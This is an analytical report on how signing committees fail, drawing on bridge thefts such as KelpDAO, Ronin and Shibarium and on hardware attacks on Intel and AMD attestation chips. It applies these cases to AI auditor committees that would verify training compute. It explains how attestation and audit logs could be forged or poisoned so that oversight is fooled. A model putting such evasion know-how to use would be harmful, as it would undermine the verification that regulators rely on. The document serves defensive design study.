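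Magickbase's *Force Bridge User Compensation Plan Announcement* (2025) calls the theft an internal exploit and identifies the suspect as one of the company's own key holders, acting alone. One insider was therefore able to do what should have required three key holders, and the loss was about $3.8 million. The same altered software could also have reached validators run by four different companies if they had all taken their upgrades from Magickbase.

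In September 2025, Shibarium, a blockchain tied to the Shiba Inu token, lost $2.4 million according to the catalogue, or $4 million according to The Block's *Shiba Inu's Shibarium preps bridge restart and plans user refunds* (2025). Ten of its 12 validators signed a false record of the chain's state, which the attacker used to withdraw assets. Ahmadvand and colleagues place the ten validators' signing keys in one account with Amazon Web Services' key-management service. But Shiba Inu's *Shibarium Bridge Security Update* (2025) says the signing keys were "primarily" in that service and were occasionally used on developers' machines. It lists four possible routes for the attacker, including a compromised developer machine and the project's move from one cloud provider to another. The project's investigators had not yet confirmed any of them.

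Shibarium's rule required signatures from validators with more than two thirds of the total voting power, which depended on how many BONE tokens people had staked with each validator. Bitcoinist's *Shiba Inu Team Issues Explosive Update On Shibarium Bridge Exploit* quotes the team's explanation that the attacker used a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction, to acquire 4.6 million BONE and assign them to one validator. That pushed the validator's voting power past two thirds, and the compromised internal validators co-signed. Weighting committee members by something an outsider can borrow adds a weakness separate from where the committee keeps its keys.

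The team's reasons for running so many validators itself are perhaps the most useful part of its account for designers of AI auditor committees. Many outside applicants were unknown and would not verify their identities, early approaches to professional operators came to nothing, and validators on an internal network seemed safer. Shiba Inu now says "that judgment was wrong". Each validator may well have been harder to break into than a stranger's would have been, but anyone who got inside the network could reach most of the committee. An AI agreement that accepts only a few trusted auditors, all on one secure system, would make the same trade-off.

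The catalogue has other cases of this kind. In July 2026 the trading platform AFX, which ran all seven of its bridge's validators, lost $24 million when an attacker obtained five of their keys, enough to meet the bridge's two-thirds threshold. The attacker got them through one internal management system with privileged access to all seven. At Poly Network in 2023, a whole quorum's keys leaked from one software build environment, at a cost of $4.4 million. In the Mixin theft, also in 2023, $200 million was reportedly stolen after an attacker compromised a cloud database holding signing material, but reports do not identify exactly which keys were in it.

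### Harmony: two keys were enough

Harmony's Horizon bridge lost $100 million in June 2022, and accounts differ on how many validators it had. Halborn, a security company, described five validators, two of whom had to approve. Ahmadvand and colleagues read the bridge's Ethereum contract as it stood before the theft and found that it required two signatures out of four. Two reports from the time agree with them. Fortune (2022) cites Xuxian Jiang of the security company PeckShield, who said the rule was at least two of four. CryptoSlate's *Harmony Protocol’s Horizon bridge exploited, $100M stolen* reproduces a public warning from April 2022 that listed the same contract, its four owners and its threshold of two.

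The contract's own record should show that the bridge required two of four keys. Halborn's figure may describe a later set of signers, since Harmony changed the arrangement after the theft, and Rekt's *Harmony Bridge* notes that the required number rose to four. Under either figure, the thief needed two keys.

Crypto News Australia's *Harmony Protocol's Multi-Sig Wallet Compromised in $100 Million Heist* reports a statement by Harmony's founder, Stephen Tse, that Harmony itself had encrypted and stored the private keys, and that no single machine could access more than one of them in readable form. Separate machines gave some protection against a fault in one of them, but all the keys still depended on one organisation's staff and procedures. This was a problem in addition to the low threshold, because raising the threshold to three would have required one more key from the same organisation.

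| Bridge | Rule on paper | Who could meet it | Loss in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | One company, with four keys of its own and access to a fifth | $540 million |
| Harmony, 2022 | 2 of 4 | One organisation, which stored the keys | $100 million |
| Multichain, 2023 | Joint signing by several servers | One person, through a cloud account | $126 million |
| Force Bridge, 2025 | 3 of 4 | One company, which ran all four validators | $3.8 million |
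| Shibarium, 2025 | More than two thirds of voting power | One team's validators, with borrowed voting power | $2.4 million |
| AFX, 2026 | Two thirds of 7 | One company, through one management system | $24 million |

### Two thefts without a clear explanation

Orbit Chain lost $82 million on the last day of 2023. The withdrawals carried valid signatures, and some reports suggest the signers were concentrated, but the operator disputes that anyone stole validators' keys. Orbit is one of the catalogue's 11 stolen quorums, so $82 million of the $1,095 million depends on a contested account.

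Gravity Bridge, which connects Ethereum to the Cosmos blockchains, lost $5.4 million in May 2026. The thief had keys with two thirds of the voting power. No one has documented how the thief got them, and the operators have not disclosed how independent the signers were. The theft might be another case of shared control, or the first in this record in which a thief broke into many separate parties.

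That second possibility would be notable, because none of the 11 stolen quorums is a clear example of it. In seven, the catalogue attributes enough keys for a quorum to one organisation or system, though there is some doubt over Mixin. Harmony stored its own keys. Two smaller cases, Garden Finance and QANX, each involved a single powerful key. Orbit is the eleventh case. There is also no clear case of separate members agreeing to sign something false. The suspected insider at Force Bridge acted alone, and nobody has established who emptied Multichain.

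### When the signers were not at fault

In February 2022 an attacker took $320 million from Wormhole, the bridge with 19 Guardians. No Guardian's key was compromised, but a bug in the program that checked signatures let the attacker create assets without valid signatures. The loss would have been the same if the Guardians had been 19 companies with nothing in common. Some of the other large losses were of this kind. A 2023 review of bridge hacks by Belenkov, Callens and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, describes how Binance's bridge accepted a manipulated proof of a deposit that did not exist. An AI committee would face a similar risk if the software a rival state used to check the committee's signatures had a bug.

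A more awkward case came after the catalogue closed, in September 2026, when hackers withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, from Liquid without stealing a signing key. Liquid is a separate blockchain linked to Bitcoin, and 11 of its 15 signers must approve any withdrawal of bitcoin. Narula (2026), who cautions that this early account may contain errors, explains that a bug in Liquid's software let the hackers create Liquid tokens with no bitcoin behind them. The signers made their two usual checks, that the hackers had destroyed the right number of tokens and that the bitcoin was going to an approved address. Both checks passed, so the signers released the bitcoin. The hackers, who presented themselves as well-intentioned, soon returned 3,400 bitcoin.

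Narula argues that 100,000 signers would have added no meaningful protection at Liquid. The reason differs from Wormhole's, because Liquid's bug was in software that the signers themselves relied on to tell valid tokens from false ones. Some computers on the network ran older versions without the bug and rejected the false transaction, which briefly split the chain in two. If enough signers had used independently written software, they might have refused to sign.

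By the catalogue's test, Liquid would presumably count as a code failure, because the software allowed something it should have blocked. It was also a common-cause failure, since one flaw misled the signers together. THORChain lost $11 million in a similar failure in May 2026, when a new member of its signing group exploited a flaw in a shared cryptographic library to reconstruct the group's key. The catalogue counts this loss among code bugs. The division between code and set-up failures therefore does not match the division between independent and shared failures. If only stolen quorums counted as evidence about shared vendors, cases in which the vendor supplied software would be left out.

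### How much weight the record can bear

Ahmadvand and colleagues acknowledge that they have no comparison group of bridges that were never robbed, which limits what anyone can infer from a pattern among the robbed ones. For example, if 80% of robbed bridges kept their keys within one organisation, but 80% of all bridges did too, the figures would give no sign that the practice increased the risk. Nobody has published the actual share for all bridges.

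The individual cases are stronger evidence than the pattern. At Ronin and AFX, investigators traced several signatures to a single point of entry, a finding that holds regardless of how other bridges store their keys. The cases show that shared control can let an attacker obtain all five required signatures through one break-in, and that capable attackers look for such openings. They do not provide a rate that could replace the assumed 1% or 5% in a calculation of forgery risk.

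A few large thefts dominate the totals. Ronin alone accounts for about half of the $1,095 million lost to stolen quorums, and KelpDAO accounts for 92% of the losses from forged evidence. KelpDAO, Mixin and Multichain together make up 63% of all losses since 2023. Adding Liquid's $320 million to the code failures would cut the headline figure, the share of losses since 2023 attributed to set-up, from 88% to about 66%. The claim that committees now fail mainly through their set-up is therefore less certain than the catalogue's sensitivity checks suggest.

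The classifications also involve judgement. The list of incidents labels 13 thefts as stolen quorums, but the published count of 11 and total of $1,095 million match the list only if Gravity Bridge and an earlier theft from Anyswap, in 2021, are counted as code bugs. That is defensible for Anyswap, whose signing software leaked a key through a mathematical error, but harder to justify for Gravity Bridge, because nobody has documented how its keys were lost. Sources also disagree about the root cause of the Force Bridge theft. Behnke (2025), in *Explained*, attributes it to access control in the bridge's contracts, whereas Magickbase says the contracts had no vulnerability.

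Sources differ on the number of bridge thefts and the total losses. Azad and colleagues cite a dataset of 49 exploits with losses of nearly $4.3 billion, while the catalogue lists 72 incidents but smaller total losses. Such differences can result from how each source defines a bridge and which date it uses to price stolen tokens.

Ahmadvand and colleagues work for the Monad Foundation, which supports the Monad blockchain, and their paper also presents a method for scoring bridges on how they are set up. They have an interest in showing that set-up matters and that code audits miss it, which is a reason to check their percentages. The main facts about Ronin, Force Bridge and Shibarium, however, come from the companies that lost the money and had to admit how few people had been in control.

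A similar record for AI committees would probably be less complete. A stolen deposit eventually leaves somebody unable to withdraw, which is how Sky Mavis learned of its loss. If a developer obtained false signatures about a training run and kept the resulting model secret, the deception might never be discovered.

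## How honest signers were fed false data in the KelpDAO theft

On 18 April 2026, a bridge belonging to KelpDAO released 116,500 tokens, worth about $292 million, after honest signers attested to a transfer that had never happened. It was the catalogue's largest loss since the start of 2023. Unlike the thieves at Ronin, Force Bridge and AFX, the KelpDAO thief did not need signing keys.

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its users have deposited to earn returns. Its bridge locks rsETH on Ethereum and issues copies on other blockchains, using the LayerZero protocol to carry messages between them. LayerZero Labs published the fullest account of the theft, a forensic report, on 18 May. Two security companies it had hired, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, contributed to the report, and both attribute the theft to North Korea.

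### Required and optional verifiers

Many bridges have one committee for all their users, but each LayerZero application chooses its own verifiers, or DVNs. The application lists required and optional DVNs and sets how many of the optional ones must agree. The receiving contract accepts a message only if every required DVN and at least that many optional DVNs attest to the same contents.

For example, an application might require DVN A and any two of B, C and D. An attacker would then have to deceive or compromise A and two of the others, while an outage at A alone would stop the bridge. Applications can use other kinds of proof, but according to L2BEAT, a website that assesses bridges, DVNs validate nearly all messages for tokens built on LayerZero's standard.

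A 2-of-2 set-up has two required DVNs and no optional ones, so either can block a message by not attesting. A 1-of-1 set-up has a single required DVN. According to LayerZero Labs, KelpDAO switched from 2-of-2 to 1-of-1, with the LayerZero Labs DVN as its only verifier. LayerZero Labs' report gives no date or reason for the change.

A single private key controlled the ordinary blockchain account that had authority over these settings. KelpDAO may have protected that key in ways the blockchain does not show. Still, whoever held it could reduce the number of verifiers from two to one, so even the 2-of-2 set-up was no more secure than that key.

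An application sets its verifiers separately for each route, meaning one direction between two blockchains. The forged message used the route from Unichain, a smaller blockchain, to Ethereum. But all the routes into Ethereum drew on the same locked rsETH, so a false message on one could release tokens that backed copies on other blockchains.

### From a developer's computer to a valid signature

On 6 March 2026, the attacker tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into copying a malicious code repository. The developer was on the team that ran the company's RPC nodes. The attacker gained remote access to the developer's computer and stole session keys, the temporary credentials that keep a user logged in. LayerZero Labs required several forms of identification at login, but a stolen session key can give an attacker access once the real user has passed those checks.

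From 30 March, the attacker used the session keys to explore the company's cloud systems. These were not signing keys, so the attacker could not use them to attest to anything. Between 16 and 18 April, the attacker altered the running software on two internal RPC nodes so that the nodes could return forged answers.

The signing service also read from outside data providers. On 18 April, the attacker flooded the providers with traffic until they could not respond, and the service fell back on the two altered nodes. The nodes reported that someone had sent 116,500 rsETH from Unichain and that the transaction was final. The signers attested to it, the relay service delivered their signatures, and at 17:35 UTC the contract on Ethereum released the tokens.

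The flood's start time is uncertain. LayerZero Labs' May report puts it at 16:30 UTC, 65 minutes before the theft. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, gives a time equivalent to 17:20 UTC, only 15 minutes before the theft. In either case, the outside providers had to be unavailable for only a short time.

Outsiders could check whether the transfer had occurred. Hypernative (2026), a security company, queried Unichain through several providers and found no record of the message or of any rsETH being destroyed. Only about 49 rsETH existed on Unichain at the time, so the transfer in the forged message was more than 2,300 times the available supply. A signer that compared the transfer amount with the supply would have had good reason to refuse, if the supply figure came from a node the attacker had not altered.

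KelpDAO says the LayerZero Labs DVN signed two more forged transactions, worth over $100 million, which failed because KelpDAO had paused its contracts. LayerZero Labs says the attack compromised no other transactions. Both statements could be true if LayerZero Labs counted only transactions that released funds.

### Which layers held

LayerZero Labs divides the defences into five layers and assigns responsibility for each.

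| Layer | Responsible, according to LayerZero Labs | Result on 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent DVNs | KelpDAO | Failed: there was no second DVN to disagree |
| Waiting until the source transaction is final | LayerZero Labs | Ineffective: the forged data showed a confirmed transaction |
| Protection of the signing keys | LayerZero Labs | Held: investigators found no evidence of theft |
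| Data supply to the signers, and access to it | LayerZero Labs | Failed: two nodes gave false answers and the outside providers were unreachable |
| Signature check on Ethereum | The contract | Held: the signatures were genuine |

The two layers that worked as intended could not have stopped this attack. Secure keys ensure that a signature comes from the right signer, and the contract checks that it does, but neither shows whether the signed event happened. The waiting period also failed, because the signers got the confirmation count from the same nodes that had reported the fake transaction.

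The number of signatures the LayerZero Labs DVN required made no difference either, because its signing service read only from the altered nodes during the attack.

An attacker who steals a signing key can sign anything until the owner or the contract's managers disable the key, whereas one who feeds false data to an honest signer can obtain only statements the signer is willing to make, and only while the false data is arriving. Honest signers can therefore protect themselves with plausibility checks, such as comparing a transfer with the supply, but an attacker with the key would skip those checks. Storing the signing keys more securely would not have prevented the KelpDAO theft, and replacing them would not have ended the attack.

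### Why the altered nodes looked normal

LayerZero Labs was monitoring its nodes, but the altered nodes sent the forged answer only to the DVN. They sent correct answers to every other internet address that queried them, including the company's monitoring tools, so comparing those answers with outside providers' answers would have shown no discrepancy. To detect the attack, LayerZero Labs would have had to compare what its DVN received with what an independent observer saw.

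Security software on the developer's computer did not detect the break-in, and the attacker deleted files afterwards. Investigators reconstructed part of the method from memory records left when the node software crashed, but they never recovered the component that decided which answers to change. The evidence that the nodes answered selectively is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they did it.

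The April statement described the two nodes as independent because they ran on separate clusters with no direct connection. LayerZero Labs later added that the clusters were in two regions. That separation would help if a power cut hit one region, but one team administered both nodes, and the attacker reached both clusters with one developer's credentials.

The outside providers were a better safeguard, since the attacker apparently could not make them return false answers. But the attacker only had to make them unreachable, because the signing service continued without them. If it had stopped signing until they returned, the attack would have caused a delay instead of a theft. Ahmadvand and colleagues account for this difference in their scoring method. They give the second-lowest score to a system that silently switches to backup nodes without requiring agreement. The highest score requires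 at least three providers, agreement on the message's contents, and a refusal to sign if a check fails.

It is less clear how many nodes had to agree before the theft. COIN360 reports that KelpDAO cited a review by the analysis company Chainalysis, which found that one node's answer was enough by default. This claim is second-hand. The number makes little difference to the outcome because the attacker controlled both of the remaining nodes, but if one answer was enough, the attacker may not have needed to alter the second node.

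### The dispute over blame

In its April statement, LayerZero blamed KelpDAO's choice of a single verifier. It said it had consistently advised using several, and that it and others had told KelpDAO about good practice. KelpDAO replied the next day. Unchained reports that KelpDAO said the single-verifier set-up was LayerZero's own documented default, and that LayerZero had given no specific warning in a communication channel open since January 2024.

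KelpDAO published a longer rebuttal on 5 May. It included screenshots of Telegram messages in which an alleged LayerZero Labs employee approved the 1-of-1 set-up, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. KelpDAO also argued that the breach occurred on servers LayerZero ran and that LayerZero's monitoring missed it.

Three days later, LayerZero (2026) apologised for its communications and said it had "made a mistake" by allowing its DVN to be the only verifier for high-value transactions. It admitted that it had not checked what its DVN was securing. *LayerZero apologizes for response to major DeFi hack* (Brownell, 2026) called this a significant retreat from the company's first response. LayerZero still maintained that the protocol itself had worked as designed. It has since refused to let its DVN be an application's only required verifier.

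LayerZero's claim about its advice and KelpDAO's claim about the default can both be true. OpenZeppelin, a security company, notes that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two independent DVNs, but that the default configuration used only one, run by LayerZero Labs.

The alleged change from 2-of-2 is harder to reconcile with KelpDAO's account. If LayerZero Labs is right, someone with authority over KelpDAO's settings removed a verifier, rather than just leaving a default in place. Unchained reports that a blockchain researcher known as Banteg could not prove which configuration KelpDAO had first deployed, but observed that LayerZero's default was the same configuration LayerZero had criticised. Since applications change these settings through public transactions, the blockchain should show when the change occurred, but not who had advised KelpDAO to make it.

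LayerZero Labs was defending its business when it wrote the report, so its account is more reliable on what happened inside its servers than on how to divide the blame. Even by that account, the theft required failures by both parties. KelpDAO decided how many verifiers to require. LayerZero Labs ran the nodes that the attacker altered, and it had agreed to sign even though nobody else would catch its errors.

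### How common the set-up was

Many other LayerZero applications also relied on one verifier. KelpDAO's rebuttal cited figures from the data company Dune on 2,665 active LayerZero application contracts at the time of the theft. As yyctrader reports them, about 47% (roughly 1,250 contracts) had a minimum of one DVN, 45% had two, and about 5% had three or more.

LayerZero's apology gives much smaller figures, saying the theft affected one application, or 0.14% of the total, and about 0.36% of the value of assets on LayerZero. Those percentages cover only what was robbed, while Dune's figures include everyone who used a similar set-up. The two sources also use different totals, probably because one application can have contracts on several blockchains. If one application is 0.14% of LayerZero's total, that total is only about 700.

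Neither set of figures measures how much money depended on a single verifier. Dune's data counts every contract equally, whether it holds nothing or $300 million. It also counts verifiers without tracing where they got their information, so we can't tell from it whether the DVNs in a 2-of-2 set-up were independent.

Anyone could have seen KelpDAO's single-verifier setting on the blockchain before the theft. Code auditors had no particular reason to check it, because the assumption behind it lay outside the scope of a smart contract audit, according to Runtime Verification, a company that checks software. The arrangement of RPC nodes behind the DVN was not visible on the blockchain, so an outside assessor could have learned about it only from LayerZero Labs.

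### Would a second verifier have stopped it?

LayerZero Labs argues that a second independent DVN would have forced the attacker to compromise two sets of signers, servers or data sources at once. Ahmadvand and colleagues reach a similar result with a computer model that replays past thefts with better defences. Their model assumes that an independent verifier reads its own data and therefore blocks this kind of attack, so the result cannot show whether a real second DVN would have had a separate data source.

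The theft cannot show this either. KelpDAO's bridge had only one verifier, so the case demonstrates that a poisoned data supply can deceive one company's signers. It does not demonstrate that a committee of separate parties failed together. What a second DVN would have done is an inference from how the attack worked, and the answer depends on what the two DVNs shared:

- If the second DVN ran its own nodes under separate administrators, it would have found no transfer on Unichain and refused to attest. The theft would have failed unless the attacker could also corrupt those nodes.
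- If it relied on the outside providers that the attacker flooded, it would have received no answer. Waiting would have blocked the theft, but switching to a backup would have made the result depend on who controlled the backup.
- If it read from LayerZero Labs' altered nodes, it might have received correct answers, because the nodes returned forged ones only to the LayerZero Labs DVN. An attacker who knew about the second DVN could presumably have added it as a target.
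- If it had its own nodes but the same developer could administer them, the stolen credentials might have opened both sets.

A second verifier would therefore have stopped the theft if deceiving it required a separate break-in. In the second case, an attacker who could only stop the shared provider from responding would mainly have threatened to halt the bridge. False answers from that provider to both DVNs would have defeated the 2-of-2 rule.

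Such a bridge would also have looked safer from outside, because it would not have shown KelpDAO's visible warning sign, a requirement for only one verifier, and its shared data source would have remained hidden. Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore require off-chain evidence before they credit a bridge with diverse data providers.

### Auditors who read the developer's logs

The same weakness could affect the imagined committee of seven AI auditors, five of whom must sign. Suppose all seven rely on logs from a server run by the developer or its cloud company to learn how much computing a training run used. If the logs omit half of the computing, all seven will reach the same wrong total, even if they are honest, work for different firms and guard their signing keys well, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

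The KelpDAO case involved no AI auditors, so this parallel rests on the mechanism. The auditors' position would be worse in one respect, because a developer that keeps its own logs already controls them, while the thief needed six weeks and stolen credentials to corrupt the data. A cloud company may have less reason to falsify records, but an attacker who broke into its systems could deceive every auditor who relied on it.

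The auditors could not solve this by occasionally testing the log server, because it could give them one record and the developer's engineers another, just as the altered nodes returned correct answers to monitoring tools. The auditors' copies would match each other, so they would need to compare them with the records the engineers used, or with a measurement the developer did not supply, such as readings from the auditors' own network or power meters.

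Finding an independent record would also be harder than it was for the bridge. Hypernative could check Unichain through several providers because many computers keep copies of a public blockchain. The developer may control every copy of a private training run's records, so the auditors would have to arrange their own measurements before the run began.

The auditors would also need a rule for when those measurements stopped. LayerZero Labs' signing service continued with the sources it had left, and auditors facing a deadline might likewise accept the developer's logs while their own meter was offline. Withholding their signatures for that period would be safer, but an ordinary equipment fault could then delay an honest developer. A dishonest developer might be able to disconnect a meter in its own building more easily than the KelpDAO thief could cut off outside data providers.

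## Laboratory attacks on attestation chips

Auditors who distrust a developer's logs could instead ask for signed reports from chips with a trusted execution environment (TEE). Even the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to forge these reports, but in 2025 two university teams defeated this protection on Intel and AMD servers with devices that cost about $50 to $1,000.

### How a chip vouches for its code

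Intel makes two TEEs for servers. SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that may share its hardware with others. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines.

Suppose an AI developer has agreed to run an approved program that counts the computing used in training. Remote attestation lets a regulator in another country check that the program is running:

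1. When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of its initial code and data, called the measurement. Any change to the program would change the measurement.
2. A key that the owner cannot read signs the measurement. On Intel TDX, as *PAL*M* (2026) describes, the processor first authenticates the measurements and then passes them to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that prepares the report for outsiders.
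3. A chain of certificates, each a signed statement about who holds a key, connects that signature to the manufacturer. The manufacturer's own key, at the top of the chain, is the root of trust.
4. A verifier checks the chain and whether the manufacturer has revoked any part of it, then compares the measurement with a reference value that the program's publisher has released.

The regulator may leave the last step to a specialist service. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) warn in *TrustMee* that the verifier's software is a risk because it has to read data that an attacker may have written. In existing designs, a bug in the code for one brand of chip can compromise verification for every brand.

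A successful check identifies the code the chip loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, points out that this does not show the code is correct.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Both teams fitted an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and its memory. A TEE encrypts what it stores in memory, so an eavesdropper should learn nothing useful. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces the attacks to a weakness in that encryption. If the TEE writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same, and an attacker can use the repetition to recover secrets.

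WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only read the memory traffic. The attack broke SGX's attestation using a device built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reports that extracting a server's attestation key took no more than 45 minutes.

Battering RAM, by a team led from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, interferes with memory signals using a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The device behaves normally when the server starts, then "turns malicious" (researchers quoted in The Hacker News, 2025) and redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls. The team extracted an Intel key used for attestation and bypassed attestation on up-to-date AMD servers.

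The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then moved from DDR4 memory to DDR5, which newer servers use. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes equipment that a hobbyist could assemble for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The researchers extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations from a fully updated machine with Intel's "UpToDate" status. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no TEE protection, and the report would verify against Intel's certificates.

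Their result on AMD's newest processors was narrower. They extracted signing keys from cryptographic software inside a protected virtual machine, rather than the processor's own attestation key.

Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network designed to run private contracts. Each of its validators keeps the same master key inside a TEE, so compromising one server was enough to expose the whole network's private data, regardless of how many separate parties ran the others.

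| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Intel products affected | SGX on third-generation Xeon | SGX on third-generation Xeon | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 |
| AMD products affected | None shown | SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP, including Zen 5 processors |
| Nvidia products affected | None shown | None shown | GPU attestation, through the processor |
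| Access needed | Physical access to the server | Brief physical access to the server | Physical access to the server |

### The makers' replies and the attacks of 2026

Intel and AMD both said their products were never meant to withstand these attacks. Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It kept to that position for the newer processors in its *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said it planned no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). An older Intel white paper had advertised some protection against "limited forms" of physical attack on memory, so a buyer might reasonably have expected more protection.

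Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains that Intel normally fixes a flaw with an update, and that attestation then shows which machines have installed it. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update can change the encryption built into current processors, so that process does not work here. Intel recommends an integrity setting on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but the setting does not remove the repetition that TEE.fail exploited.

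Intel's older SGX for personal computers had a stronger design that varied the encryption with every write, but Chuang and colleagues note that it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, compared with a terabyte on servers. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued false attestations with a stolen but genuine Intel key. Intel revoked the key in November 2025 by updating its revocation lists, but a verifier with an old copy of the list would still accept the forgeries. Revocation also depends on Intel learning of the theft, and a developer secretly forging reports would have no reason to reveal it publicly, as the researchers did.

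In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone, without opening the server, to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attack requires full control of the server's software and firmware, which a data centre's owner has. Anyone with the secret can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including one with all the latest fixes. AMD said no action was needed because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so a verifier could refuse reports from that generation.

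Another attack, TDXRay, lets a malicious cloud company infer private data from virtual machines that TDX protects. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that careful programming inside the TEE can prevent this. The attack concerns secrecy, so it matters less to a regulator who mainly needs to know that a report is genuine.

### Two vendors in one chain

AI training runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's recent ones can attest to their own state. But to do so, a GPU needs a central processor with its own TEE, and that processor is the anchor of trust, according to *C8s* (2026). The verifier checks the two chips' reports together, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes for Intel TDX.

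A regulator should not treat reports from two manufacturers as a double check, because forging one can be enough to defeat both. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the Intel report, they could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's attestation while running work outside any TEE, without extracting a key from a GPU.

If each manufacturer's part has an independent 1% chance of compromise, an attacker who must compromise both has a 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, chance of success. If either is enough, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 1 in 50, which is less secure than relying on one manufacturer. TEE.fail demonstrated only that a break on the processor's side is enough, but a regulator who wants to know what a GPU computed needs both reports to be true.

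Verification also depends on Nvidia, which runs the services that check its GPUs' reports, supply the reference values and give the status of certificates. Intel's attestation service forwards GPU evidence to Nvidia to check. Seven auditors who used these services would all be relying on the same company. Outsiders also have limited means of examining the system, because its only open-source component is one piece of driver software. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relies on informed speculation to fill some gaps.

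### Different brands with the same weakness

Intel and AMD both chose memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and Battering RAM and TEE.fail affected both. A committee might nonetheless count the two companies as independent because they are competitors with separate designs. If five members of a nine-member committee use Intel processors and four use AMD, a list of members that might fail together, grouped by brand, would contain a set of five and a set of four. It should also contain a set of all nine to account for an attacker with physical access.

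The overlap is only partial. TEE.fail extracted Intel's attestation keys but not AMD's, while Shen and Qin's attack works on AMD processors and TDXRay on Intel's. Committees that mix TEE brands would therefore still gain protection against many flaws, but less than if the brands were independent. Two products from one company can overlap more, since SGX and TDX attestations depend on the same Intel-signed program, which holds the key that TEE.fail extracted.

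Different processor brands can also share a weakness through a supplier. *Hello Again* (2026) describes attacks on laptops with Intel and AMD processors. Both kinds of laptop use flash memory chips with protected counters to stop an attacker from restoring old data. Some chips from one supplier, Winbond, leaked the secret key that protects those counters. AMD's systems also had a separate flaw in how they used the counters, which left them vulnerable even with a sound memory chip. The attacks were on laptops, not server TEEs, but comparing only the processor brands would not have revealed the shared part.

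Even brand diversity may be scarce. In networks that rent out computing from many owners, most enterprise providers use Intel processors that support TDX, often with Nvidia GPUs, according to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026).

### When the prover owns the data centre

The chipmakers' position makes sense for ordinary cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server wants to keep its data from the cloud company's software and staff, but can usually assume that the company won't fit spy devices to its own machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* states explicitly that the customer trusts the company with physical control of the hardware but not with running the software.

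An AI agreement removes the reason for that trust. The developer under inspection is the prover, and it may own the building, employ the technicians and want to deceive the verifier. It can practise on spare servers for months and choose when to open the real ones, without having to break in. KU Leuven's researchers warn that maintenance staff or a state could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace, and here the maintenance staff may work for the attacker.

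Defenders of TEEs can answer that someone else could guard the hardware. Large AI data centres are few and hard to hide, so inspectors could seal the servers, watch the doors and check that each report comes from a machine inside. Chuang and colleagues themselves recommend location checks and lists of approved processors, and say that blockchain projects have started to adopt them. In Sakurai's proposal, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and a verifier rejects reports from machines without one. This check adds a few milliseconds.

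These certificates help only if the signer is trustworthy. Sakurai's design excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines, so a developer's certificate for its own servers would prove little. Intel has proposed a similar scheme, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) set out in a draft standard, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. They state that an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer. Their draft has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and they advise validity periods shorter than the five years that Intel's software sets by default. The draft allows someone other than the owner to sign, so an international inspectorate could do it.

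The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai compares with these schemes, comes closer to what rival states would need. Several independent organisations keep a joint register of processors and their locations. Members may see a machine in person or fit it with tamper-evident beacons, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. This is stronger evidence than a developer's word, but the register is also kept by a committee and relies on the assumption that most members are honest.

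Inspections would also have to start early, because a developer could extract a key, remove the interposer and present a clean server a week later. Sakurai suggests resetting, at installation, the platform information that an attacker could use for forgery. Inspectors could supervise that reset, seal the server and treat a broken seal as grounds to reject its reports. Guards and seals can plausibly restore much of the missing assumption, but they add people whom both states must trust. They would also not stop a software attack like Shen and Qin's.

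### From one server to thousands

The laboratory attacks show that forgery is possible and put a rough ceiling on the cost of equipment, but like the record of bridge thefts, they provide no rate for calculating the risk of forgery. The researchers worked on machines they controlled, with no guards to avoid, and an attack that leaves no trace would rarely appear in any record.

The laboratory attacks do not show that a developer could deceive inspectors across a whole data centre. Suppose a declared training run uses 20,000 GPUs in 2,500 servers. If extracting a key took 45 minutes per server, as in WireTap, one device running continuously would need 78 days, and ten devices would need about eight. A state could easily manage that, but the estimate leaves out opening and closing each server, failed attempts, differences between processors, and the difficulty of keeping the technicians quiet.

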